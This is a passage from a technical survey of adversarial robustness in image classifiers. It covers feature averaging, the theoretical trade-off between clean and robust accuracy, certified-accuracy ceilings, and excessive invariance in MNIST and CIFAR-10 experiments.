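At the centre of a positive cluster, the first term is d and the second is 0. The attacker moves the input a distance t in the direction of S₋ − S₊, a vector of length √(kd). The score then falls to d − t√(kd), which reaches zero at t = √(d/k).

With 3,072 dimensions and ten clusters, this distance is 17.5. The cluster centres are 78.4 apart, so a boundary halfway between them would allow a radius of 39.2. With 100 clusters, the averaging network's radius would shrink to 5.5, while the radius for the halfway boundary would not change. Small changes to the score, one from each cluster's direction, add up as they do across many pixels in the attack on a linear classifier.

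Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, had already proved that networks of this kind are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, without identifying the exact weights. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once gradient flow fits the training data well enough, it moves towards a network that classifies new inputs correctly but fails under perturbations on the order of √(d/k), however many units the network has. A single perturbation, added for one class and subtracted for the other, fools all such networks on nearly every input.

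Their result also holds when the clusters are so tight that every input lies within a fixed distance of its cluster's centre. An attacker then needs a perturbation on the order of √d to fool a nearest-neighbour classifier, but a much smaller one to fool the trained network. Tight, well-separated clusters in the input space therefore do not guarantee that training will find a robust network, even when one exists.

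Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that the weights converge to averages, and Li and colleagues later proved this in a slightly simpler setting. As a remedy, Min and Vidal proposed changing the units instead of the labels. They raise each unit's output to a power p and rescale it, so that the unit responds mainly to inputs that point in almost the same direction as its weights. In their experiments with ten clusters, ordinary units learned the two class averages. With p = 3, the units learned the individual cluster centres, and the network was much more robust.

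Li and colleagues propose labelling the clusters, and prove that a network trained to identify them aligns each unit with a single cluster centre. Summing the cluster probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands attacks of size on the order of √d. Cluster labels alone do not guarantee this robustness. Li and colleagues also construct a network that identifies the clusters almost perfectly but is as fragile as the averaging one, although gradient descent does not converge to it.

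Experiments on CIFAR-10 tested the idea by merging the first five classes into one and the last five into another. Networks trained on all ten labels were more robust at the two-class task than networks trained on only the two merged labels. The same was true for telling odd digits from even ones. The theorem requires d to be at least on the order of k¹⁰, or ten billion for ten clusters, so these experiments suggest that the effect extends well beyond the proven case. None of the networks were adversarially trained, so the results do not show how much finer labels would add to adversarial training.

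Feature averaging also produces blocks, since each positive unit is about equally aligned with all the positive clusters. In this theory the blocks are a sign of fragility, but in Bai and colleagues' experiments they accompany robustness. The difference may come from the data. The clusters of a class in Li and colleagues' model share only their label, while cats and dogs share visible features such as fur and legs, which a small perturbation cannot easily remove. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) uses a model closer to the cats and dogs case, in which each of three classes has its own robust feature and shares another with each of the other two.

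### Whether tight clusters cause robustness

Tight clusters seem to accompany robustness more than they cause it. The best causal evidence comes from the penalties of Bui and Bai and their colleagues, which change the clusters directly. These penalties help, but adversarial training accounts for most of the robustness. On MNIST, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 87 points, and all the components of Bui and colleagues together added another 7. On CIFAR-10, the further gains for larger networks ranged from less than one point to about three.

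Other experiments show that a network can form tight clusters on clean images without being robust. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compares several networks and finds that the undefended one has the tightest clusters on clean images, but they lose their structure under attack. Among the defended networks, the one trained to keep each class's features close to a fixed point has the tightest clusters on both clean and attacked images.

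When Min and Vidal trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones, a higher power p made the networks more robust but made their features collapse less, the opposite of what we would expect if tightness caused robustness. They suspect that the reduced collapse explains the gain, since it leaves the network with more distinct patterns within each class. They have not proved this, and the units did not learn the individual digits.

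Recent defences aim for different arrangements of the class clusters. *3D-ANC* (2025), a defence for classifiers of three-dimensional shapes, spaces the class centres at equal angles, as in neural collapse. *CCAR* (2026) argues against that arrangement because it spreads information across all the features. It uses separate blocks of features instead, leaving nearly inactive regions to absorb perturbations. *CÆNL* (2026) also controls the shape of the clusters, but does not assume that compact features on clean inputs make a classifier robust.

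*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares seven ImageNet models and finds that the regions of input space they assign to each class have fewer dimensions in the more robust models. A region with fewer dimensions lies further from a random image, which may make it harder to reach by accident. But the models come from different research groups, so other differences between them could explain the correlation.

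In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) measured how far attacks move an image's features relative to the distances between images. They tested 48 small networks trained on handwritten digits and compressed the features to three dimensions before measuring. The average movement was never larger in adversarially trained networks than in undefended ones.

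Ismalej and colleagues also report that defences can rank in opposite orders on accuracy and feature stability. Of the defended networks, those that lost the least accuracy under the attack they were trained on had the least stable features. But that attack was weak, because it moved only the most sensitive pixel by the full ε, whereas the fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by that amount. At the same ε, an undefended network lost 5.5 points of accuracy under the weak attack and 23.2 under the fast gradient sign method. Most of the disagreement could therefore come from testing the networks against attacks of unequal strength.

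A comparison under the same attack is more informative. The table shows the results for the fast gradient sign method at the largest ε.

| Training | Accuracy lost under attack | Movement of features, relative to the typical distance between images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| Adversarial, weak attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| Adversarial, fast gradient sign method | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

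Training on the weak attack achieved more than half of the stronger method's reduction in feature movement, but only a quarter of its reduction in accuracy loss. This is possible because features that move less can still cross the decision boundary.

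## The loss of clean accuracy that remains with unlimited data

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy partly because there are too few training images. But some of the loss can remain however much data we collect, because the most accurate classifier and the most robust one may be different functions.

### Two inputs in each other's perturbation balls

Suppose the data contain only two inputs, a and b, which are equally common and lie in each other's perturbation balls. The true class is 1 with probability 0.9 at a and 0.3 at b, and otherwise 0. Labels can vary like this when an input leaves out something relevant. Zhang and Sun give the example of a picture that looks like a cat but may show the back of a dog.

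A classifier can answer in four ways:

| Answer at a | Answer at b | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 0% |

The first row is the Bayes classifier, which is right 90% of the time at a and 70% at b. Each ball contains both points, so one of its two predictions is wrong whatever the true class, and its robust accuracy is zero. The best robust classifier predicts 1 everywhere, which lowers clean accuracy by 20 points.

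Adversarial training leads to this second classifier. Let q_a and q_b be the probabilities that the model gives to class 1. Overall, 60% of inputs belong to class 1, and for these the attacker picks the point with the lower probability. For the other 40%, the attacker picks the point with the higher one. The average worst loss is therefore

−0.6 ln min(q_a, q_b) − 0.4 ln(1 − max(q_a, q_b))

If the two predictions differ, raising the lower one to match the higher reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The best predictions are therefore equal, and the adversarial loss reaches its minimum of 0.67 when both are 0.6. A model that predicts the true probabilities, 0.9 and 0.3, has an adversarial loss of 1.64. More data would only make the estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 more precise.

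Clean accuracy would not fall if the probability at b were 0.6 instead of 0.3. The Bayes classifier would then predict label 1 at both points and score 75% on both measures. Adversarial training would give a probability of 0.75 at both points, which is wrong at each but still leads to label 1.

With two classes, an unrestricted model and unlimited data, class probabilities that vary inside a ball reduce clean accuracy only if they vary enough to change the most probable class. If that class never changes inside a ball, then wherever a model gives it a probability below 50%, raising that probability to 50% cannot increase the adversarial loss. The best robust model can therefore keep all the Bayes classifier's labels.

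### A robust error that the true probabilities do not minimise

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the trade-off on the usual definition of robust error. Let p(x) be the true class probabilities at x and q(x) the model's. They write the usual definition as

R = E [ max over x′ in the ball of KL( p(x) ‖ q(x′) ) ]

This error compares the model's prediction at a nearby point x′ with the true probabilities at the centre x. It favours what Pang and colleagues call local invariance, because only a model that is constant throughout each ball can reach zero error. If the true probabilities vary within a ball, predicting them exactly does not minimise the error. In the two-point example, doing so gives an error of 0.91, while a constant prediction of 0.6 gives 0.21. Pang and colleagues consider this a paradox, because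 in ordinary supervised learning the true probabilities are always the best prediction.

Their replacement is the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, which changes one symbol:

SCORE = E [ max over x′ in the ball of KL( p(x′) ‖ q(x′) ) ]

The model must now match the true probabilities at each nearby point, and the maximum is still taken at the point where the model does worst. Predicting 0.9 at a and 0.3 at b gives a SCORE of 0, while predicting 0.6 at both gives 0.23.

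Pang and colleagues compared the two errors on a one-dimensional problem with 60,000 training examples and a ball of radius 1. A small network trained on the usual error learned a curve that differed from the true probabilities, while the same network trained on SCORE came close to them. The experiment used the true probabilities during training, which nobody knows for photographs. A dataset usually gives one label for each image and no information about the points around it.

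### The constant C and over-smoothing

To get around this, Pang and colleagues first tried to estimate how the true probabilities change from point to point, but the estimates were too noisy. They then replaced the KL divergence with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality, so that going from one prediction to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. If we measure both errors with D, then

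|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C

where C is the average, over inputs x, of the largest distance between p(x) and p(x′) within the ball. It measures how much the true probabilities vary nearby and doesn't depend on the model. The proof applies the triangle inequality to three predictions: the model's at x′, the true one at x′ and the true one at x.

Adversarial training can help at first because lowering R lowers the upper bound on SCORE. But SCORE can be zero only when R equals C. Once R drops below C, lowering it further raises the lower bound on SCORE, and the model becomes smoother than the truth. This is how Pang and colleagues explain over-smoothing.

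In the two-point example, C is 0.6 if D is the difference in the probability of class 1. A model that predicts the true probabilities has R = 0.6 and a SCORE of 0. A constant prediction of 0.6 halves R to 0.3 but has a SCORE of 0.3, so it is further from the true probabilities.

In another one-dimensional experiment, C was about 0.12. SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 training steps, then began to rise when R reached about C, although R kept falling. Pang and colleagues suggest that this may explain robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images declines late in adversarial training. They do not call the explanation conclusive, and it is hard to check on photographs because C cannot be calculated without the true probabilities.

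### Squared error on the 2022 benchmarks

For image classifiers, Pang and colleagues did not train on SCORE itself. They still compared predictions with the label at the centre, as is usual, but replaced the KL divergence with the squared difference between the probabilities. A version of their bound covers squared distances, and training with plain distances had worked poorly. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The last two pairs of rows use larger networks and a million extra training images generated by a diffusion model.

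| Network and training | Error measure | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, adversarial training | KL | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Small, adversarial training | Squared | 82.8% | 49.6% |
| Small, TRADES | KL | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| Small, TRADES | Squared | 83.8% | 49.6% |
| Larger, extra images | KL | 86.0% | 60.7% |
| Larger, extra images | Squared, β = 3 | 88.6% | 61.0% |
| Largest, extra images | KL | 86.9% | 63.6% |
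| Largest, extra images | Squared, β = 3 | 89.0% | 63.4% |

These results were among the best on the public RobustBench leaderboard in 2022. The strongest network in the comparison had 88.7% clean accuracy and 66.1% accuracy under attack, but its training used 100 million generated images.

Much of the gain on the larger networks may come from lowering β, the weight on constancy in TRADES. With squared error, lowering β from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 86.6% to 88.6% and left accuracy under attack almost unchanged.

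In the two-point example, squared error has the same optimum as the KL divergence, a prediction of 0.6 at both points. Squared error therefore still rewards local invariance, so the gains probably have another cause. One possible cause is the logarithm in the KL divergence. Pang and colleagues note that its gradients may concentrate on examples the model has not yet learned.

Minimising SCORE exactly would bring clean accuracy in the two-point example back to 80%, but robust accuracy, as usually measured, would be 0%. Pang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the most probable class is the same throughout each ball. Under that assumption, a flexible two-class model need not lose any clean accuracy to adversarial training when data are unlimited. Over-smoothing then explains inaccurate probabilities, but the lost accuracy must have a further cause, such as limited data or a model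 that is too simple. If the most probable class changes inside the ball, the ball may be wrong for the task.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a problem in which the trade-off is unavoidable. Each input has a class y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
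- Each of d weak features is y times a small number η, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but averaging all of them reduces the noise to 0.01, a third of η, so the sign of the average gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 2η, or 0.06, can shift the mean of every weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the other class, and the sign of their average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack barely changes the strong feature, whose two values are 2 apart, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature has a clean and robust accuracy of 95%.

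Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can combine very high clean accuracy with robustness here. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, this is 19δ, so robust accuracy is at most 76% when clean accuracy is 96%, and at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%. Each point of clean accuracy above 96% lowers the limit by 19 points.

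The 19% follows from a count of the classifier's mistakes:

1. The strong feature points to the wrong class in 5% of inputs.
2. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes mistakes on at most 1% of all inputs. Even if all of them fall in this group, it gets at most a fifth of the group wrong. For the rest, it has to trust the weak features over the strong one.
3. In the other 95% of inputs, the strong feature is right. The attacker flips the weak features, which makes these inputs indistinguishable from members of the first group that belong to the opposite class.
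4. The classifier again trusts the weak features, so it is now right at most a fifth of the time. A fifth of 95% is 19%.

If some of the mistakes fall outside the first group, the cap is even lower. The argument doesn't depend on training or sample size, so it holds with unlimited data. It also covers every classifier, although *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes it as a result about linear classifiers.

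The label of a typical input here is almost certain, unlike in the two-point example. The weak features together usually favour the true class by odds of tens of millions to one. The trade-off arises because an input that almost certainly belongs to one class lies within ε of points that almost certainly belong to the other.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers of MNIST digits. Ordinary training put weight even on weakly informative pixels, while adversarial training gave them no weight. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when it used only the more informative pixels. Adding the weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

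One objection is that people seem to recognise images both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because machines use brittle features that people ignore.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, reports a related trade-off for transformers with simplified attention, which learn each new task from labelled examples in their input. After adversarial training on many tasks with Gaussian classes, these transformers approach the lowest robust error any classifier could reach, but their clean accuracy can fall even with unlimited data.

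### How far apart images of different classes are

Yang and colleagues dispute that such examples describe real images. The balls of radius ε around two images cannot overlap if the images are more than 2ε apart, so they measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest images of different classes in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image |
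|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures leave out a few faulty examples. Some are duplicate images with conflicting labels, so no classifier can be right about both copies. SVHN has one such image, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and Restricted ImageNet has three, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. SVHN also has another image with a clearly wrong label.

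If the whole distribution is r-separated, meaning that any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, then a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists. Yang and colleagues build it from distances. For each class i, let

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible input of class i) / r

and choose the class with the smallest value. The proof is short:

1. At an input x of class y, f_y is 0, because x itself belongs to the class.
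2. Every other class is at least 2r away, so its value is at least 2.
3. Moving x by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so each value changes by less than 1.
4. The value for y therefore stays below 1 and all the others stay above 1, so the classifier still answers y.

If all CIFAR-10 photographs were as far apart as those in the training set, r would be 0.106. An attack of size 0.031 could then raise the value for the true class to at most 0.29, while the values for the other classes would stay above 1.7. These values change only gradually because each fᵢ has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r.

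The theorem does not provide a way to find this classifier. It uses the distance to every possible cat, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier has only the cats in the training set. Yang and colleagues therefore tested separately whether ordinary networks can represent such a function, giving them access to the test images during training. On CIFAR-10, the networks reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, and their measurements of normally trained networks suggest that these generalise poorly.

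### What separation between samples can prove

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only samples, while the theorem covers whole distributions, so together they do not prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on all photographs. They expect both to be possible on the test sets, because images of different classes that lie close together must be rare if none appear in those sets.

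The example of Tsipras and colleagues shows how much this caveat matters. Yang and colleagues object that its classes are not r-separated, because the Gaussian noise is unbounded and the strong feature sometimes disagrees with the label. They add that the theorem requires an ε of at least 2η, whereas the ε normally used is well below the separation between classes of real images.

But samples from the example would pass the same distance test. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any feature, and with 10,000 noisy weak features, at least one difference is almost always large. Among 50,000 samples, even the closest pair from different classes would typically be about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times the ε of 0.06. For CIFAR-10 the ratio is about 7.

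By the same proof, a perfect and robust classifier would also exist for those 50,000 samples. But no classifier could have both 99% clean accuracy and robust accuracy above 19% on new inputs. The distance table and the networks trained on the test images therefore cannot rule out this kind of trade-off.

A better reason to think that most photographs are separated is that viewers usually can't notice a change of 8/255 per pixel. If people decide the true class, it rarely changes within a ball of that radius. The exceptions would be photographs that are already ambiguous.

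### How far the boundary has to move

When classes do overlap, the best robust boundary may still lie close to the best ordinary one. Morris and colleagues study two-class problems with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier. They compare the region that the Bayes classifier assigns to class 1 with the region that the best robust classifier assigns to it. Their measure is the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any point of either region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most

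- C₀√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners but is otherwise well behaved;
- C₁ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth.

The constants C₀ and C₁ depend on the data but not on ε.

Two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −1 and +1, illustrate the smooth case. Suppose 80% of inputs come from the curve at +1. The Bayes boundary is then at −0.69 and gives a clean accuracy of 88.8%. The best robust boundary is at −0.77 for ε = 0.1 and at −0.87 for ε = 0.2, so doubling ε roughly doubles the shift. Clean accuracy falls by only 0.04 points for ε = 0.1 and 0.21 points for ε = 0.2. The losses are small because the shift changes predictions only for inputs near the Bayes boundary, which are almost equally likely to belong to either class.

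The √ε bound is proved by contradiction. Suppose the best robust classifier's region for class 1 extends a distance D beyond the Bayes region. Class 0 is more probable there, by a margin that grows at least in proportion to D. Cutting a hole of radius D/2 around the furthest point would, relative to the hole's size, correct errors in proportion to that margin. It would also make class 1 inputs near the hole's edge vulnerable to attack, adding errors in proportion to ε/D on the same relative scale. If D is much larger than √ε, the hole corrects more errors than it adds, so the classifier cannot have been the best. Next to a smooth boundary, the hole can have a fixed size, which makes the added errors and the largest possible D both proportional to ε.

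An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031 and d = 3,072, that factor is 0.999, so making ε this small barely lowers the bound. By comparison, √ε is 0.18 for the same ε, regardless of dimension.

The constants still depend on the dimension, however. In the smooth case, Morris and colleagues give C₁ as d times another constant. For CIFAR-10, d × ε is about 95, and no two images can be more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so the bound is informative only if the other constant is below about 0.01. A version for finite data requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. For images of this size, that number would have almost 7,000 digits.

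The theorem limits how far the boundary moves but doesn't limit the change in clean or robust accuracy. A small move can relabel many inputs if the data are dense near the boundary. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, raising the number of weak features from 10,000 to a million lets ε shrink from 0.06 to 0.006, but the best robust classifier still loses about five points of clean accuracy. The theorem does not cover this example because it assumes the data have a continuous density, whereas the strong feature in the example takes only two values. The theorem also assumes that the density is positive everywhere, which excludes the separated classes in the theorem of Yang and colleagues.

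### A ceiling from uncertain labels

Zhang and Sun use label uncertainty to estimate how high certified accuracy can go. They argue that training for robustness in effect replaces the data with a smoothed version that spreads each input's label evenly over its ball. They prove that this smoothing never lowers the Bayes error, the error rate of the Bayes classifier. In the two-point example, smoothing turns the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.6 at both points, which raises the Bayes error from 20% to 40%.

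Their first ceiling uses a strict definition of robustness. The classifier's prediction must match every label that could occur at the input or anywhere in its ball, so an input with any label uncertainty counts as a failure. Every classifier scores 0% by this definition in the two-point example, although always answering 1 gives 60% robust accuracy on the usual measure. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that results on the usual measure can exceed the strict ceiling, and they derive a second ceiling for that measure.

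Their analysis gives a ceiling of 67.49% on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10. They compare this with the best certified accuracy at the time, which had risen from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. The ceiling falls as the perturbation ball grows, so it does not apply directly to the 81.7% that Hu and colleagues certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14.

Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that 100% should be possible on the same dataset. The two results differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about the space between the known images. Yang and colleagues treat the images as representative of everything a class contains, which leaves that space empty. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability around each image and adds the bumps together. Wider bumps make the classes overlap more, which lowers the ceiling. Because the dataset has only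 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, it provides little evidence about which width is right.

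## When the perturbation set does not match the task

If an attacker can turn a 3 into a 5 within the perturbation ball, a network has to classify that 5 as a 3 to count as robust. Researchers call this failure excessive invariance, because the prediction stays the same although the true class has changed.

### Different images with identical class scores

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea using networks without adversarial training. They built an invertible network, which loses no information about its input and so can run backwards from output to image. For ImageNet, 1,000 of its outputs serve as the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the class scores from one photograph with the ignored outputs from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting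 image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.

The network was about as accurate as a standard ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient-based search also found such images for an ordinary ResNet, although the scores matched only approximately.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, which does not push a network to use further evidence once it has enough to identify the class. To test this, they added to each training digit a single pixel whose position revealed the class. An ordinary network made no training errors but misclassified 74% of test digits that lacked the pixel. The invertible network misclassified 57%, and a penalty on class information in the ignored outputs lowered this to 35%.

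One definition of excessive invariance covers any two inputs with different true classes for which the network produces the same internal features, scores or label, however far apart the inputs are. This is too broad for labels, because if a network mistakes a single 8 for a 3, that 8 forms such a pair with every 3 the network classifies correctly. Later work therefore limits the distance between the two inputs.

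In 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* returned to the question without a distance limit. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident of a chosen class. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. But the starting noise already varies in every direction, so a fragile network that needs only a small adjustment will produce a high figure almost automatically. The experiment still shows that the network confidently labels a vast number of images that people would not recognise as anything.

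### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define two kinds of adversarial example. Both start from an image x that the network f classifies correctly, and both move to an image x* within a distance ε:

- In a sensitivity-based example, f(x*) ≠ f(x), on the assumption that the true class has not changed. This is the usual kind.
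- In an invariance-based example, f(x*) = f(x), although people would assign x* to a different class.

The same flaw can make a classifier too sensitive to some changes and too insensitive to others. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere until much of its length lies in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier then wrongly assigns it to the inner sphere. The attacker can also push a point from the inner sphere about 0.83 along an ignored coordinate, which puts it on the outer sphere without changing the classifier's answer.

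For MNIST digits, Tramèr and colleagues made invariance-based examples automatically, without consulting any network:

1. Take a test digit and choose a class it could plausibly become, such as a 4 or a 7 for a 1.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training digits of that class, and pick the version closest to the test digit.
3. Move each pixel of the test digit towards that version by at most ε.

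They made 100 images in this way for each ε, and one of the researchers altered 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label. At ε = 0.3, this happened for 21% of the automated images and 26% of the hand-made ones. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. Everyone agreed on the label of 98 of the 100 original digits, so the alterations must have caused nearly all of the label changes.

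A 2019 network was certified to classify 87% of the test digits correctly under any perturbation of up to 0.4. It gave 96% of the automated images their original label, but its labels matched people's on only 63% of them (60% according to the paper's introduction) and on 12% of the hand-made images. We would expect these results from a network that ignores the alterations, since people relabelled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees a constant label even where the right label changes.

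The hand-made images also show that robust accuracy is a poor target at this radius. A perfect classifier would change its answer whenever people do, which would count as a failure on about 88% of digits and limit its robust accuracy, as usually measured, to about 12%.

Defended networks missed more of these changes than undefended ones. On the automatically generated images that people relabelled, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time at ε = 0.3 and 51% at ε = 0.4. A network adversarially trained at 0.3 did so 0% and 16% of the time. The figures for 0.3 come from only about 21 images, but every other defence that Tramèr and colleagues tested also did worse than the undefended network.

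They then trained a series of networks with increasing radii, and agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Even networks trained with a radius below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. Excessive invariance extended beyond the training radius, although robustness did not. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, yet it agreed with people less often than the undefended network on changes of 0.3 or more.

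Adversarial training may have the opposite effect on class scores. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work on robust networks in which it was hard to find inputs of different classes with nearly the same scores. Adversarial training may therefore reduce the failure that Jacobsen and colleagues first described, even as it makes the predicted label less responsive to small input changes that alter the true class.

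### Why the test set does not reveal the problem

The r-separation of MNIST hides the problem. Its classes are so far apart that neither training nor ordinary testing includes a 5 inside the ball around a 3, even at a radius of 0.4.

MNIST also makes large radii unusually easy to defend because its pixels are nearly all black or white. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. An attacker with a limit of 0.4 can raise a black pixel to 0.4 or lower a white one to 0.6, and rounding undoes both changes. A person would still see a new grey stroke on the black background. At a radius of 0.5, every ball would contain the same uniformly grey image, so a classifier could be robust on only one class.

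Tramèr and colleagues use a simple model to explain how a network can learn to be too robust. One feature, equal to +0.5 or −0.5, defines the true class, and a second feature is +1 or −1. Suppose the second feature agrees with the class in 50.5% of all possible inputs but in about 95% of the dataset, because the people who collected the data left out unusual cases. A classifier that uses only the second feature then has a robust accuracy of about 95% on the dataset for ε = 0.99. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature alters the true class without altering the classifier's prediction. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may act like the second feature. It is a poor guide to whether a drawing is an 8 in general, but it predicts 8s fairly well in this dataset, even under changes of 0.4.

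If the problem comes from such features, varying them during training should help. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits before each attack, and the resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large radii still did worse than an undefended network. In 2023, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* reported that no existing method improved robustness to invariance-based examples while preserving robustness to the usual adversarial examples.

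### Why no single radius is enough

A smaller radius would exclude the class-changing images, but it would also exclude harmless changes of the same size. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size changes each pixel value by about 5% of its range and leaves the bird easy to recognise.

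Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives an image x a different true class, and let x₂ be the image it produces. The distance disagrees with meaning around x if some other image x₁ is further away than x₂ but still has the same class as x. There are then two possibilities:

- If the radius is smaller than ε*, the ball leaves out x₁, so a network can be robust throughout the ball and still misclassify x₁.
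- If the radius is ε* or larger, the ball includes x₂, so a robust network must misclassify x₂.

A perfect classifier would get both images right, but no choice of radius gives a training objective that favours it. Choosing a separate radius for each image does not remove the conflict, because x₁ and x₂ surround the same image.

A better distance could avoid the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if, for any image, every image of the same class is closer than every image of a different class. They prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, we could store one example of each class and label any new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, with a perfect classifier, we could define an aligned distance as 0 between images of the same class and 1 between images of different classes.

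This definition requires any two cat images to be closer to each other than any cat image is to any dog image, but a defence needs only a set of changes to each image that keep its class. A very small ℓ∞ ball usually meets that condition, although it leaves out many harmless changes.

Another option is to change the definition of robustness. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) contrasts the usual "constant-in-the-ball" definition with an "exact-in-the-ball" one, which requires the correct label at every point in the ball. Under the exact definition, a network should change its answer when a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5. The SCORE error of Pang and colleagues applies a similar idea to probabilities. Applying either one requires the right answer at points that nobody has labelled.

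### From digits to colour photographs

The MNIST experiments use large radii, such as 0.4 (102/255), which is almost 13 times the 8/255 usual for CIFAR-10. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) find that attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 leave photographs looking the same. At 16/255 some begin to resemble another class, and at 32/255 many do. They base this on example images rather than a labelling study, but Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people.

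The safe radius also varies between images and datasets. Addepalli and colleagues observe that low-contrast photographs change class at smaller radii than high-contrast ones. For the house numbers in SVHN, they put the limit for unnoticeable changes at 4/255, half the radius that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues used. In ImageNet, a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is one of the dataset's classes.

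Increasing the training radius on CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9% for adversarial training and from 80.5% to 75.3% for TRADES. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the drop to images that partly change class but keep their old label. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the TRADES network trained at 16/255 was also less robust to attacks of that size than the one trained at 8/255 (10.1% accuracy compared with 19.3%), which suggests that the training itself worked badly.

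Their own method gives a better estimate of the cost. Up to a radius of 12/255, it trains for constant predictions in much the same way as TRADES. Beyond that, it alternates between two attacks:

- One attack avoids visible changes, which it measures with LPIPS, a distance between the internal features of two images. The network learns to keep its prediction.
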